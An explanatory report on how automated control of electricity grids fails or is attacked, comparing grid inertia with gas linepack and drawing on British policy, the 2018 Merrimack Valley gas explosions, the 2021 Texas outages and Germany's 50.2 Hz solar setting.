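# How automated control of electricity grids fails or is attacked, and why electrification raises the stakes

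## How an electricity grid is kept in balance, and which decisions are automatic

An electricity grid is the network of generators, lines, transformers and switches that delivers electric power. Its high-voltage part, the transmission system, moves power across a country, and lower-voltage distribution networks carry it to streets and buildings. A system operator keeps the grid in balance, largely by paying generators, batteries and big users to change what they produce or consume. In Great Britain, this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which answers to a regulator, Ofgem. The engineers in NESO's control room work on a scale of minutes and hours. Algorithmic control handles anything faster. The term covers any automatic rule or program that changes power flows, from a relay with one fixed limit to a trained machine-learning model.

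Electrification has raised the stakes of that control by moving heating, transport and industry from fuels to electricity, so a failure reaches more of daily life. The stakes have also risen because wind farms, solar panels and batteries are replacing power stations that use heavy spinning generators. A spinning generator resists a disturbance before any software acts, but most of the replacements connect through inverters, electronic devices whose software governs how they respond.

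### Frequency and inertia

A grid's frequency is the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, which is 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators in steam, gas and hydro plants turn in step with this frequency because magnetic forces acting through the wires lock them together. The wires store almost no energy, whereas a gas network can draw on linepack, the gas held under pressure in its pipes. So when users take more power than the turbines supply, the generators' energy of motion makes up the difference, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. If the turbines supply too much, the generators speed up and the frequency rises.

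Engineers call the energy in that motion inertia. They measure it in gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s), a unit that Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025) explains as stored energy in rotating machinery. For present purposes one GVA.s equals one gigawatt-second, or one gigajoule. Inertia fixes how fast frequency moves when supply and demand part company:

rate of change of frequency = f0 × ΔP / (2E)

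Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP is the power suddenly lost and E is the stored rotational energy. The 2 appears because rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so losing 1 per cent of the energy slows the machines by only half a per cent.

If a British power station delivering 1 GW disconnects without warning when the grid has 140 GW·s of stored energy, the formula gives an initial fall in frequency of 50 × 1 / 280, or about 0.18 Hz per second. Britain starts cutting off customers automatically at 48.8 Hz, and the last column below shows how long the frequency would take to fall that far if nothing responded.

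| Stored energy (GW·s) | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Seconds from 50 to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.18 | 6.7 |
| 120 | 0.21 | 5.8 |
| 102 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| 96 | 0.26 | 4.6 |

At 48.8 Hz the machines would still hold about 95 per cent of their energy. Connected equipment tolerates only a narrow range of speeds, and the machines would slow below that range long before they ran out of energy. In practice, reserves start to act within a second and demand drops a little as motors slow, so after a 1 GW loss on a healthy grid, the frequency stops falling well above 48.8 Hz.

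The rows of the table follow British policy. The minimum inertia was once 140 GVA.s. According to the trade magazine Utility Week, this was to keep the rate of change of frequency below 0.125 Hz per second, the level at which protection relays on many small generators would disconnect them. The setting on thousands of these relays therefore determined how many large power stations Britain needed to keep running. By the formula, 140 GVA.s keeps the rate below that limit only for losses up to 700 MW. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that a national programme has since been replacing the old relay limit with 0.5 or even 1 Hz per second. A grid with 102 GVA.s could lose 2 GW before it reached the lower of those two limits.

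Ofgem approved a cut in minimum inertia to 120 GVA.s in 2023. In December 2025 it withheld approval for a further cut to 102, mainly because NESO had given too little detail about its assumptions. It approved that cut on 28 May 2026 in a second letter, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). NESO is to lower the minimum first to 110 and then to 102, with at least ten weeks of trials, so the minimum in force depends on how far those trials have got. NESO expects the change to save up to £96 million a year. Maksud and Lakshminarayana give NESO's current target as 96 GVA.s, which is below the approved figure.

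Ofgem asked Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde, whether this is safe. Bell (2026) argued in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* that inertia is useful but not indispensable, because any store of energy will do if there is enough of it and the grid can draw on it quickly enough. A spinning generator gives up energy as soon as it slows, while a battery has to measure a deviation in frequency before acting on it, so the frequency falls more steeply at first. A battery can also run out of charge, whereas a generator that stays in step with the grid still has energy to give at 48 Hz.

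The arithmetic supports Bell. Lowering the minimum from 120 to 102 means frequency would reach 48.8 Hz about 0.9 seconds sooner after a 1 GW loss, which still leaves nearly five seconds for batteries that need about one. But the arithmetic can't show whether the batteries' controllers will work when needed, and Bell asked NESO for better evidence on this. NESO replied in a supplementary report that the lower minimum does not materially increase the risk. Its published odds have changed, though. In Ofgem's December letter, the chance of frequency dropping below 49.2 Hz with a minimum of 120 was once in 23 years. In the May letter it was once in 7.3 years, improving to once in 23 with another 200 MW of fast battery response.

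### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from place to place, and operators must keep it within limits at each one. Voltage depends mainly on reactive power, which is power that flows out and back again in every cycle and does no net work. It arises in alternating-current circuits when the waves of voltage and current fall out of step. Motors and heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, which lowers voltage, while underground cables and lightly loaded lines produce it, which raises voltage. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so a surplus does little to relieve a shortage on the other side of a country.

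Controllers on large generators continuously absorb or supply reactive power to steady the local voltage. Operators also switch capacitor banks in and out and adjust transformer ratios with tap changers. Fossil-fuelled stations have supplied much of this support, as well as inertia, and NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* describes both as shrinking significantly as those stations run less. In December 2026, *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported contracts for six synchronous condensers and two grid-forming batteries as replacements. A synchronous condenser is a spinning machine with no turbine, which provides inertia and reactive power without generating electricity. A grid-forming battery has an inverter that maintains its own voltage wave, whereas an ordinary inverter follows the wave already on the grid.

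Voltage that climbs too high can disconnect generators just as low frequency can, and it was central to the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

### The layers of control

*Protection* is the fastest layer. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency at one spot and opens a switch when the reading passes a set limit. For a short circuit on a high-voltage line, this typically takes around a tenth of a second, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. Operators can have longer to respond to overheating. In Bell's example, a line is carrying more than it can sustain indefinitely but less than its 20-minute rating, so the control room has up to 20 minutes to redirect the flow. Loss-of-mains protection, which recurs in the cases that follow, disconnects a small generator when its local network appears to have broken away from the main grid. It infers this from a fast change in frequency or a sudden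 jump in the timing of the voltage wave, but a large disturbance far away can also produce either.

*Inverter and generator controls* act over fractions of a second to a few seconds. They measure voltage, current and speed at the machine's terminals and adjust its output. Inverters have strict current limits, so near a short circuit they can supply much less current than a spinning generator of the same size. No human takes part in these adjustments. The main opportunity to intervene comes months earlier, when engineers write, test and update the software. Bell points out that manufacturers may put similar code into many installations, so one error can occur in all of them, though an update can also correct it everywhere.

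*Frequency reserves* come next: generators, batteries and flexible users that NESO pays to stand ready. They measure frequency and change their power without waiting for an instruction. The fastest British battery services begin at half a second and reach full delivery at one second, according to Maksud and Lakshminarayana. The Nordic countries have a longer sequence of reserves. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) describes Sweden's, which has a fast reserve that responds in about a second, others that respond within seconds, an automatic restoration reserve that responds within five minutes, and a manual reserve that responds within fifteen and is the only one a person chooses to activate.

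The staged automatic responses worked in 2011, when the Oskarshamn 3 nuclear reactor disconnected and the grid lost 1,400 MW of supply. Frequency fell to 49.36 Hz in about ten seconds and was back at 49.8 Hz within 25 seconds, which would have left an operator almost no time to act.

*Central dispatch* is the layer run from the control room. Staff and software compare forecasts and metered flows with what the grid can carry, then instruct plants to produce more or less. They have minutes, sometimes hours, to do this. If inertia is running short, NESO typically orders synchronous generators to start, even when the grid doesn't need their power (NESO, 2026). In its costing, NESO assumes it pays a gas plant £112.50 per megawatt-hour to run at 250 MW and a wind farm £42.50 per megawatt-hour to reduce its output by the same amount, for a total of nearly £39,000 an hour. NESO has proposed paying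 for inertia alone, at up to 30 minutes' notice.

Operators still start some emergency measures by telephone. On 2 June 2026 NESO called Britain's distribution companies and asked them to lower voltage by 3 per cent, which they did by running scripts that move tap changers. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) showed that demand fell by about 250 MW, or 1.1 per cent. Before 2008 operators had expected the same step to cut demand by 5 per cent. NESO attributes the smaller effect partly to power electronics, many of which draw more current when voltage drops and so use about as much power as before.

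*State estimation and alarms* do not directly change power flows. State estimation software computes the most likely condition of the whole grid from thousands of imperfect meter readings, and dispatchers act on the result. They have minutes to correct an error if they notice it. Bell relays a complaint that 2.8 per cent of the power-flow meters on Britain's transmission system send NESO readings with the sign reversed, so that power flowing north appears to flow south. The software should detect such consistent errors, and Bell could not establish what harm they had done.

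*Aggregators and price-following software* are hard to place in an ordering by speed. An aggregator is a company whose software controls many customers' devices as one resource. Price-following software charges a car or heats a tank when electricity is cheap. Both can switch devices instantly, but the system operator may have little view of those devices and no way to stop them. New Power's *NESO to relax metering requirements for aggregated BM participants* describes a permanent exemption that lets up to 300 MW of aggregated devices into Britain's central balancing market on looser metering rules. But another NESO proposal, summarised by the legal news service Mondaq, would bring generators as small as 1 MW into the same market in steps from 2027, partly so that NESO can see what they are doing. In the United States, Stockton's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) found that most states impose no mandatory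 cybersecurity rules on aggregators.

Since 17 June 2026 NESO has been buying an extra 200 to 400 MW of fast battery response because unexpected swings in power were pushing frequency outside its normal range. NESO had not found the cause of the swings when it announced the purchase.

### The N-1 rule, load shedding and cascades

Operators can't afford to guard against every failure, so they usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N large components to keep working after it loses any one of them. If the sudden loss of the largest power station would take frequency too low, they buy more reserve, add inertia or turn that station down in advance. The British version of the rule lists "secured events", which include the loss of any single generating unit or circuit and some double failures, such as the loss of both circuits on one line of pylons. The frequency thresholds are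 as follows.

| Frequency (Hz) | What it means in Britain |
|---|---|
| 49.8 to 50.2 | Normal operating range |
| 49.65 | Trigger for a fixed block of reserve, under revised terms |
| 49.5 | Statutory lower limit; after a dip, frequency should be back here within a minute |
| 49.2 | Lowest point NESO plans for after the loss of a single generating unit |
| 48.8 | First of eight stages of automatic load shedding |
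| 47.5 | Below this, generators need stay connected for only 20 seconds |
| 47.0 | Below this, generators may disconnect at once |

Load shedding is the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid. Relays in local substations measure frequency and disconnect whole districts in stages until demand falls to match supply. Bell thinks collapse is probably inevitable once generators start disconnecting at 47 Hz. Britain has never had to restart its grid from a complete shutdown.

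The N-1 rule is a planning minimum, and grids sometimes survive worse. According to the consultancy blog Watt-Logic (2024), Britain lost 1,000 MW from a cable to France and 383 MW from a gas plant on one day in December 2023. Frequency fell below the statutory limit, but there was no load shedding. Nordic grid operators plan for a loss of up to 1,450 MW. Myrén and colleagues report that the Nordic grid lost 2,130 MW in April 2023, and frequency fell to 49.3 Hz in eight seconds before reserves and imports raised it again.

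The rule is weakest when faults are likely to occur together. It works well when faults are independent, because two rare events seldom coincide. But Bell cites evidence that the fault rate on an overhead line can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times higher in storms than in normal weather, and notes that the events that triggered British load shedding over the past 20 years all involved linked outages. NESO does not buy enough reserve to cover every combination of losses, which it estimates would double its spending on fast low-frequency response.

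A cascade is a chain of disconnections in which each one causes the next. In one common form, a line fails and its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. One of them overloads and its protection disconnects it too, leaving the remaining lines to carry still more. A fall in frequency can also cause a cascade. When a power station fails, frequency can fall fast enough to trigger loss-of-mains protection on small generators, and their disconnection worsens the shortage. Every relay in these sequences may be working as designed, since each one protects a single piece of equipment and does not measure the state of the wider grid.

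Load shedding can go wrong because a relay that cuts off a district with many solar panels also removes their generation. Bell questions whether Britain's scheme still suits a grid with so much solar generation. Excess generation is also a risk. If frequency rose to around 52 Hz, so many generators might disconnect at once that the surplus would become a shortage within moments.

### Four causes of control failure

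The simplest cause is a *wrong setting*. The device measures correctly and follows its rule, but the rule contains the wrong number. For example, some relays disconnect small generators when the grid's frequency changes by 0.125 Hz per second. That setting was harmless when there were few such generators, but became dangerous once they supplied a sizeable share of demand. Changing the number on one relay costs little, but changing it on many thousands takes a long time.

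A *wrong measurement* makes a sound rule produce a bad action, as with the reversed meters. A relay can also respond correctly to a local reading that misrepresents the whole grid, because frequency changes at different rates in different places during a disturbance. Bell found that NESO's frequency studies use a simplified model with one frequency for the entire country. The model suits quick comparisons between policies, but it can represent these local effects only through assumptions added by hand.

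*Harmful interaction between controllers* is harder to find, because no single device is at fault and each passes when tested alone. Britain has had several episodes of oscillation in recent years, apparently because control systems were responding to one another. Price-following software can cause similar trouble without any electrical link between the devices. If thousands of chargers switch on at the start of a cheap half-hour, each saves its owner money, but together they cause a large jump in demand. Bell understands that such jumps already appear in frequency records, though they are still too small to require much extra reserve, and suggests small random delays as a remedy.

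The last cause is *hostile command*. The settings, readings and interactions may all be in order, but the equipment carries out an instruction from someone with no right to give it. The electrical effect can be identical to that of an accident. If 1 GW of demand appears at once, frequency falls at the same rate whether the demand was triggered by a tariff or by an intruder. But an attacker can choose a combination of events that would almost never occur by chance, which undermines the probabilities behind the N-1 rule. Stockton sees the danger in weaknesses that many small generators and their control systems share, since one flaw could then halt production in several regions at once.

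Real events often combine these causes. For example, a relay setting can go unnoticed for years and cause harm only when a fault elsewhere changes the grid's frequency fast enough to trigger the relay.

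## Why a control failure spreads faster on the electricity grid than on the gas network

Gas networks also depend on automatic control. Compressors push gas through the main pipelines, and self-adjusting valves called regulators hold the pressure steady in each district. In *AI Risks for Energy Networks*, a report for the non-profit British research centre Energy Systems Catapult, Altabev and Haben (2024) accept that AI matters for both networks, but they expect the risks to be greatest on the electrical grid in future because of electrification and decarbonisation. They say this in one sentence, to explain why they concentrate on electricity, and don't compare the two networks. They also write that nobody has assessed how several interacting AI systems could cause a cascade. Their view about the grid is therefore an informed judgement, and its premises need checking separately.

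Today's reliability figures are averages over a year or two, so they are a poor guide to the rare, large failures at issue here. Energy Research Partnership's *Resilience in our Net Zero Energy System* puts the reliability of National Grid's electricity transmission at 99.999998 per cent and that of gas transmission at 100 per cent. Britain's largest gas distributor and its most reliable electricity distributor are both 99.99 per cent reliable.

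### How much each network holds in reserve

The minimum inertia of 96 GW·s at the bottom of the earlier table is 96 gigajoules, or about 27 MWh. Only about 5 per cent of that, or 1.3 MWh, is available before load shedding starts at 48.8 Hz. This is roughly what two dozen electric cars hold in their batteries.

Linepack stores far more energy. Wilson and Rowley (2019), in *Flexibility in Great Britain's gas networks*, combined hourly records from the national pipelines and the four local network companies for January 2013 to March 2018. On average, the high-pressure pipes held 4,405 GWh. Most of this also cannot be used, because the pressure has to stay above a safe minimum. A better measure of usable storage is the difference between a day's highest and lowest linepack. From October to March, that difference exceeded 377 GWh on half of all days and once reached 690 GWh.

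These records are old, but the national pipelines still hold about the same amount of gas. Energy Dashboard's *GB Gas Supply, Demand and Linepack*, a website that displays the pipeline operator's data, shows about 348 million cubic metres in them in 2026. At the 11 kWh per cubic metre that Wilson and Rowley use, this is about 3,800 GWh, compared with an average of 3,743 GWh for the same pipelines in their data.

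| Store | Usable energy | How long it could cover a 1 GW shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines slowing from 50 to 48.8 Hz, starting with 96 GW·s | 1.3 MWh | 4.6 seconds |
| Britain's four pumped-storage plants, when full | 28,000 MWh | 28 hours |
| Gas linepack, typical winter daily swing | 377,000 MWh | 16 days |

The last row overstates gas's advantage a little. Operators raise the pressure overnight and draw it down through the day, so by a cold evening much of the swing has already been used. Gas also has more demand to meet. Wilson (2025), in *20-minutes on gas linepack storage per domestic meter*, reports that during a cold snap on 19 November 2025 Britain's local gas networks delivered 2,354 GWh, while national electricity demand was 940 GWh. If all supply had stopped that day, the spinning machines could have met electricity demand for about a tenth of a second before load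 shedding began. The typical winter swing in the local gas pipes alone, 220 GWh, could have met gas demand for a little over two hours.

Pumped storage, which generates electricity by releasing water from a high reservoir, is the wrong kind of buffer for a control failure, despite its respectable showing in the table, because it depends on a controller, as a battery does. Gas in a pipe expands as soon as the pressure ahead of it drops and, like a spinning rotor, responds without a controller. A pumped-storage plant can therefore cover the loss of a power station very well and still be useless, or harmful, when the fault is in the measurement or the program.

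### Speed, and the time left for people

Pressure changes travel through gas at about the speed of sound, some 400 metres per second, so a fault 100 kilometres up the pipe takes around four minutes to have any effect. Linepack, the gas stored in the pipes, then spreads that effect over hours. On an electricity grid, generators hundreds of kilometres from a fault start to slow within about a second.

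The difference matters most when the automatic action is wrong. Suppose faulty software cuts the flow into the British gas network by 3 GW and nobody notices for an hour. The pipes lose 3 GWh, less than 1 per cent of the typical winter swing, and an engineer can reverse the error before any customer is affected. A 3 GW error on the electricity grid would need an automatic response within a couple of seconds. By the time an engineer had read the alarm, either reserves would have made up the shortfall or relays would have disconnected customers.

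Both networks serve millions of devices, but the gas network can tolerate far more of them switching on at once. Wilson counts 25 million domestic gas boilers in Britain, which would burn gas at a rate of 450 GW if they all fired together, even at the small size of 18 kW each. If a million of them fired in the same minute, they would use 0.3 GWh of gas in that minute, about a thousandth of the typical winter swing. Some street mains might not supply enough gas, since engineers size them on the assumption that boilers don't all run at the same time. On the electricity grid, a million 2.8 kW heaters switching on together would add 2.8 GW of demand. With 96 GW·s of stored energy on the grid, frequency would start to fall at 0.73 Hz per second and would reach 48.8 Hz in 1.6 seconds if nothing responded.

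Such coordination is unlikely while each device follows its own thermostat, but it becomes easier as more devices take instructions from apps and aggregators. The Energy Research Partnership expects the number of active participants in the energy system to grow from hundreds to millions. The group could not decide whether this makes a cyberattack more or less dangerous. A system with millions of participants has fewer single points whose loss would be serious, but it gives attackers more ways in and is harder to protect. The advantage also depends on devices failing independently, and devices that run the same software may not.

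### What electrification adds

*Enhancing Resilience in UK Energy Networks* (Wilkinson, Manning and colleagues, 2024) sets out seven published scenarios in which Britain reaches net zero emissions by 2050. In these scenarios, electricity demand in 2050 is 75 to 189 per cent higher than in 2019. More than 90 per cent of cars are battery-electric in every scenario. The share of heat supplied by heat pumps is much less certain, ranging from 23 to 72 per cent, depending mainly on how much hydrogen the scenario assumes. The scenarios date from 2019 to 2023, so they are more useful as a range than as a forecast.

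The November 2025 cold snap gives an idea of how much load would move to the grid. Between 15 and 19 November, daily demand rose by 986 GWh on the local gas networks and by 174 GWh on the electricity grid, so gas met about 85 per cent of the combined increase. If heat pumps had replaced all the gas burned on the 19th, the grid would have had to supply another 670 to 800 GWh that day on top of its 940 GWh. This assumes that boilers turn 85 per cent of their gas into heat and that heat pumps deliver 2.5 to 3 units of heat per unit of electricity. The estimate is somewhat high, since local gas is also used for cooking and industry.

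Peaks are a bigger problem than daily totals. Wilson and Rowley cite an earlier finding that local gas demand can rise by as much as 116 GW in three hours as heating comes on in the morning. On the same assumptions, heat pumps that followed this pattern would add 33 to 39 GW of electricity demand in three hours. For comparison, average electricity demand on 19 November was 39 GW. The real increase should be well below 33 to 39 GW, because heat pumps run for longer and more evenly than boilers, and insulation or hot-water tanks can spread the load further. Wilson and Rowley warn that, without such measures, moving heat to electricity will also move too much of the work linepack now does onto the electricity grid.

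The grid has little stored energy to draw on. In the same records, Britain's pumped-storage plants never released more than 7.9 GWh in any three hours, while the gas pipes once released 251 GWh in three hours.

Electrification can make frequency fall faster by increasing the amount of power that can switch at once. Higher total demand does not by itself have this effect, because it does not appear in the frequency formula. In three of the seven scenarios, those from the grid operator, electric cars could feed between 16 and 39 GW back into the grid by 2050, and software would control when they did so. The upper figure is as large as the country's average demand on that cold November day.

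Electrification also makes any given failure more harmful. A household with a gas cooker and a petrol car can still cook some hot food and drive when the power goes off, at least until petrol stations run dry. If that household switches to electric cooking, a heat pump and an electric car, one failure cuts off its cooking, its heating and, once the car's charge runs out, its transport. Altabev and Haben's scenarios of car charging and price signals start from this concentration of load.

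### What decarbonisation adds

Decarbonisation is a separate change from electrification, though the two usually happen together. A country could electrify its heating with gas-fired power stations and keep plenty of spinning generators. It could also cut emissions by sending hydrogen to boilers and keep a pressurised pipe network. One of the seven scenarios gets 34 per cent of its heat from hydrogen. Wilson and Rowley think engineers would need detailed studies to know how much linepack a hydrogen network could offer. The amount would probably be less than today's, because hydrogen carries about a third as much energy as natural gas in the same volume at the same pressure.

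Low inertia results more from choosing wind and solar than from cutting carbon. Wind supplies between 40 and 78 per cent of electricity in the seven scenarios. The lowest share is in "Clockwork", Energy Systems Catapult's own scenario, which gets 50 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Nuclear plants have heavy turbines and generators that provide inertia much as coal plants did. On that decarbonised grid, the half of the Catapult's argument that rests on low inertia would be considerably weaker.

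Where inertia falls, the same loss of power makes frequency drop faster, by 37 per cent with 102 GW·s of stored energy compared with the old British minimum of 140 GW·s. Batteries can make up for this, as Bell argued, but only if their settings are right, whereas a steam turbine's inertia comes from its mass and doesn't depend on settings. Decarbonisation by wind and solar therefore makes the grid's stability depend more on testing control settings and less on the mass of spinning turbines, even in a country that doesn't electrify its heating.

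### The Merrimack Valley explosions, September 2018

On 13 September 2018, a gas control failure set fire to homes in three Massachusetts towns within minutes. This is the best evidence against the conclusion, suggested by the measures above, that the gas network tolerates control failures far better than the electricity grid. *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains unusually clearly how a sound control rule caused the disaster without any software fault.

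Columbia Gas of Massachusetts ran a low-pressure network there, built in the early 1900s with cast-iron mains. Fourteen regulator stations reduced the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch (psi) to about 0.5 psi, and the gas then went straight into customers' homes. Each station had two regulators in series, one working and one as a backup. A small pipe called a sensing line carried the main's pressure back to each regulator, which opened further if the pressure fell and closed a little if it rose. A generator's governor uses the same kind of feedback loop.

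The company was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew following its written instructions cut the old main off from the network. The sensing lines for both regulators at the Winthrop Avenue station, about half a mile away, were still attached to the old main. Nothing was feeding that pipe, so its pressure fell, and the regulators opened to correct the drop. This could not raise the pressure in the disconnected pipe, so they kept opening until they were fully open, and high-pressure gas poured into the network that served homes.

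Later tests showed that both regulators worked as designed. The backup did not help because it took its reading from the same dead pipe. Engineers call this a common mode failure. In the terms of the previous section, it was a wrong measurement.

The monitoring centre was in Columbus, Ohio, and its staff could watch the pressures but had no remote control over the valves.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
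| 3:57 p.m. | Recorded pressure begins to rise sharply |
| 4:04 p.m. | First high-pressure alarm in Ohio |
| 4:06 p.m. | The controller telephones a technician in Massachusetts |
| 4:11 p.m. | Lawrence fire department receives its first notification |
| 4:30 p.m. | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears the gas rushing through and shuts the regulators |
| 5:19 p.m. | A company manager finds 2.5 psi in a house, about five times the normal level |
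| 7:24 p.m. | The manager confirms that crews have closed the valves that isolate the network |

One person died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Ambulances took 22 people to hospital, and seven more firefighters had minor injuries. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. The authorities asked more than 50,000 residents to leave, and the electricity company cut the area's power to avoid igniting the escaping gas. Columbia Gas shut off gas to 10,894 customers, some only as a precaution. Most got their gas back by 16 December, three months later, and about 2,300 families spent part of that time in hotels, flats and trailers.

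Before this accident, the NTSB had investigated seven cases over 50 years in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure lines. One, in El Paso in 1977, had nearly the same cause, and another, in Chicago in 1992, killed four people. Columbia's parent company had warned staff in 2015 that damage to a sensing line could cause a "catastrophic event". But its precautions covered only digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away.

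The Merrimack Valley accident shows that the argument from linepack is incomplete. Stored gas protects a network against a shortage, but here the fault was an excess, and the pressure held in reserve upstream drove gas into the houses. People also had little time, as seven minutes passed between the first alarm and the first notice to the Lawrence fire brigade. Repair was far slower than it usually is after a power cut. An electricity company can restore a whole district by closing a few switches, whereas a gas company has to send someone into every building, first to shut off the meter and later to check the pipes and relight the appliances. The company also replaced the old system with a high-pressure one, which probably took up part of the three months.

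Still, the failure stayed inside one local network. Gas moves down through separate pressure levels, and excess pressure at the bottom does not travel back to the pipelines that supply other towns. Frequency has no such boundary, because every district on a connected grid shares it. The new system in the Merrimack Valley has a regulator and a safety valve at each home, and the NTSB considers it highly unlikely that too much pressure in such a main would affect several customers. So the accident supports a narrower claim than the Catapult's. A control failure can spread much further on the grid, but on a low-pressure gas network it can do more damage to the homes it reaches, and just as suddenly for the residents.

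### Texas, February 2021

The gas and electricity networks depend on each other, because gas-fired power stations need gas, and gas wells and processing plants need electricity. During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, gas shortages reduced electricity generation, and power cuts reduced the gas supply further. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the body that sets North American reliability standards (NERC), describes how this happened.

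Extreme cold in Texas disabled power stations of every type and froze gas wells. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of action, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand. Early on 15 February, frequency fell so far that operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays disconnected another 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. They ordered enough demand to be disconnected to lift frequency back above the threshold after just over four minutes. The disconnections peaked at 20,000 MW. Over 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died, mostly from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

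Local electricity companies had lists of customers they must not disconnect. Hospitals and police stations were on the lists, but most of the gas production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not. Some of the unlisted sites therefore lost power during load shedding, which reduced gas output further and left power stations with even less fuel. The grid operator, ERCOT, did not carry out the disconnections itself and had not foreseen this effect.

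The loop made the shortage worse but did not start it. Freezing and bad weather caused 58 per cent of the fall in gas production, while loss of power caused between 21.5 and 23.5 per cent (FERC and NERC give both figures). Some of those power cuts came from storm damage, not load shedding. Sixty per cent of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems first had them before any load shedding began. Stored fuel and linepack, the gas already in the pipes, also delayed the effect on some power stations.

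Texas supports, in one respect, the argument that electrification raises the stakes. Many homes there use electric resistance heaters, alone or as a backup for heat pumps, so demand climbs steeply in severe cold. ERCOT's forecast for an extreme winter peak was 14.3 per cent below what customers would have used.

The storm also caused a fault similar to the one in Merrimack. Many power stations measure pressure and water level through narrow, water-filled pipes called sensing lines. When these froze, they gave false readings, and automatic protection shut down working equipment. One coal unit disconnected while producing 577 MW because a frozen line indicated too much water in its boiler drum. Frozen sensing lines and their transmitters caused more of the freeze-related outages than anything except ice on wind turbine blades.

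A gas failure in Britain could strain the electricity grid even if it didn't affect any power stations. Wilson estimates that £1 billion would buy about 28 million electric heaters of 2.8 kW, roughly one for every domestic gas meter. If the gas went off in cold weather and one home in ten plugged in such a heater, electricity demand would rise by 7 GW. The rise would take hours, so control room staff could prepare for it, but local cables might be overloaded.

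### Boilers, gas accidents and batteries

Nearly all modern gas boilers need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls, so a blackout already leaves most British homes without central heating. Replacing boilers with heat pumps changes little in that respect, but it greatly increases the electricity needed to heat a home. A boiler needs around 100 watts, which a small battery or a neighbour's generator can supply, while a heat pump may need 2 or 3 kilowatts. After a long power cut, every home is cold and needs heat at once. The gas network meets most of that surge in demand if homes have boilers, but if they have heat pumps, the grid has to meet it just as operators are trying to restore the system.

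Electrification removes gas accidents, and this argument deserves more weight than it usually gets. A home with no gas supply cannot have an accident like the one in Lawrence. But the benefit is complete only when the last customers leave a gas network, and closing the network is itself dangerous. Workers have to cut off old mains one by one while neighbouring mains stay in use, and this kind of work went wrong in both El Paso and Lawrence. The deaths in Texas also show that many people can die in cold homes without a gas explosion.

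Batteries and local generation could eventually provide a larger buffer than linepack. The scenario with the fewest cars has 21 million in 2050. At 50 kWh each, their batteries would hold about 1,050 GWh, nearly three times the typical winter swing in the gas pipes. Drivers would need most of that energy, and the cars could release it at only 16 to 39 GW in the scenarios, compared with the gas network's highest three-hour average of 84 GW. But even a small part of it would be far more than the grid's current buffer.

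Electric cars will help the grid only if their chargers and the software that directs them work properly. The cars add to the reserve that can cover the loss of a power station, but they also increase the load that one bad instruction can switch on or off. Vehicle-to-home supply, which the Energy Research Partnership lists among the technologies that could help, avoids this risk because a car can power its own house after the grid has failed without any outside signal. The house does need a switch that isolates it from the grid, and few homes have one.

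## One setting in many small generators: Germany's 50.2 Hz rule and Britain's power cut of August 2019

Small generators usually follow standard settings chosen by a national code or a manufacturer. A setting that works well in one solar plant can endanger the grid when several hundred thousand plants share it, because they all measure nearly the same frequency and reach the shutdown limit at nearly the same moment. Shutting down one 30 kW plant makes no measurable difference to the grid, but shutting down 300,000 of them together removes 9 GW. Germany found such a setting in its solar plants and changed it before it caused a blackout. In Britain, similar settings in small generators contributed to a power cut that affected more than a million customers.

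### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

Until 2011, German solar plants shut down immediately when grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This is sensible for a single plant, because high frequency means the grid has too much generation, but nobody had designed the rule for a large fleet. The German economics ministry's page *Grid-related ancillary services* describes a study by the consultancy Ecofys, which found that about 9 GW of solar could shut down abruptly on a sunny day. That equals the output of 9 to 13 large power stations, and the reserve on the connected European grid could cover only 3 GW. If a surplus of 2 GW had pushed frequency to 50.2 Hz, the shutdown would have turned that surplus into a shortage of 7 GW, more than twice the reserve.

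Frequency in Germany had already reached 50.2 Hz twice, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid disturbance of 2006, according to the trade publication NS Energy. Both events took place at night, when solar plants produce nothing. The rule never caused a blackout before Germany changed it.

NS Energy puts the possible loss at over 12 GW, more than four times the reserve, whereas BMWi's figures put it at three times the reserve. The estimates may differ because they count different plants. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), a presentation by a German industry forum on grid technology, counts only the systems that needed a retrofit and gives a total of about 9 GW. About 315,000 systems, averaging 29 kW each, fell into this group. All were larger than 10 kW and had started up after 1 September 2005, so the total excludes the small systems on family homes.

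FNN considered making the inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rose and return to normal only when it had fallen to 50.05 Hz. It also considered keeping the abrupt shutdown but setting it at different frequencies for different types of inverter, with a 30-second wait before reconnecting. The conditions for reconnecting matter because 9 GW returning all at once would push frequency straight back up.

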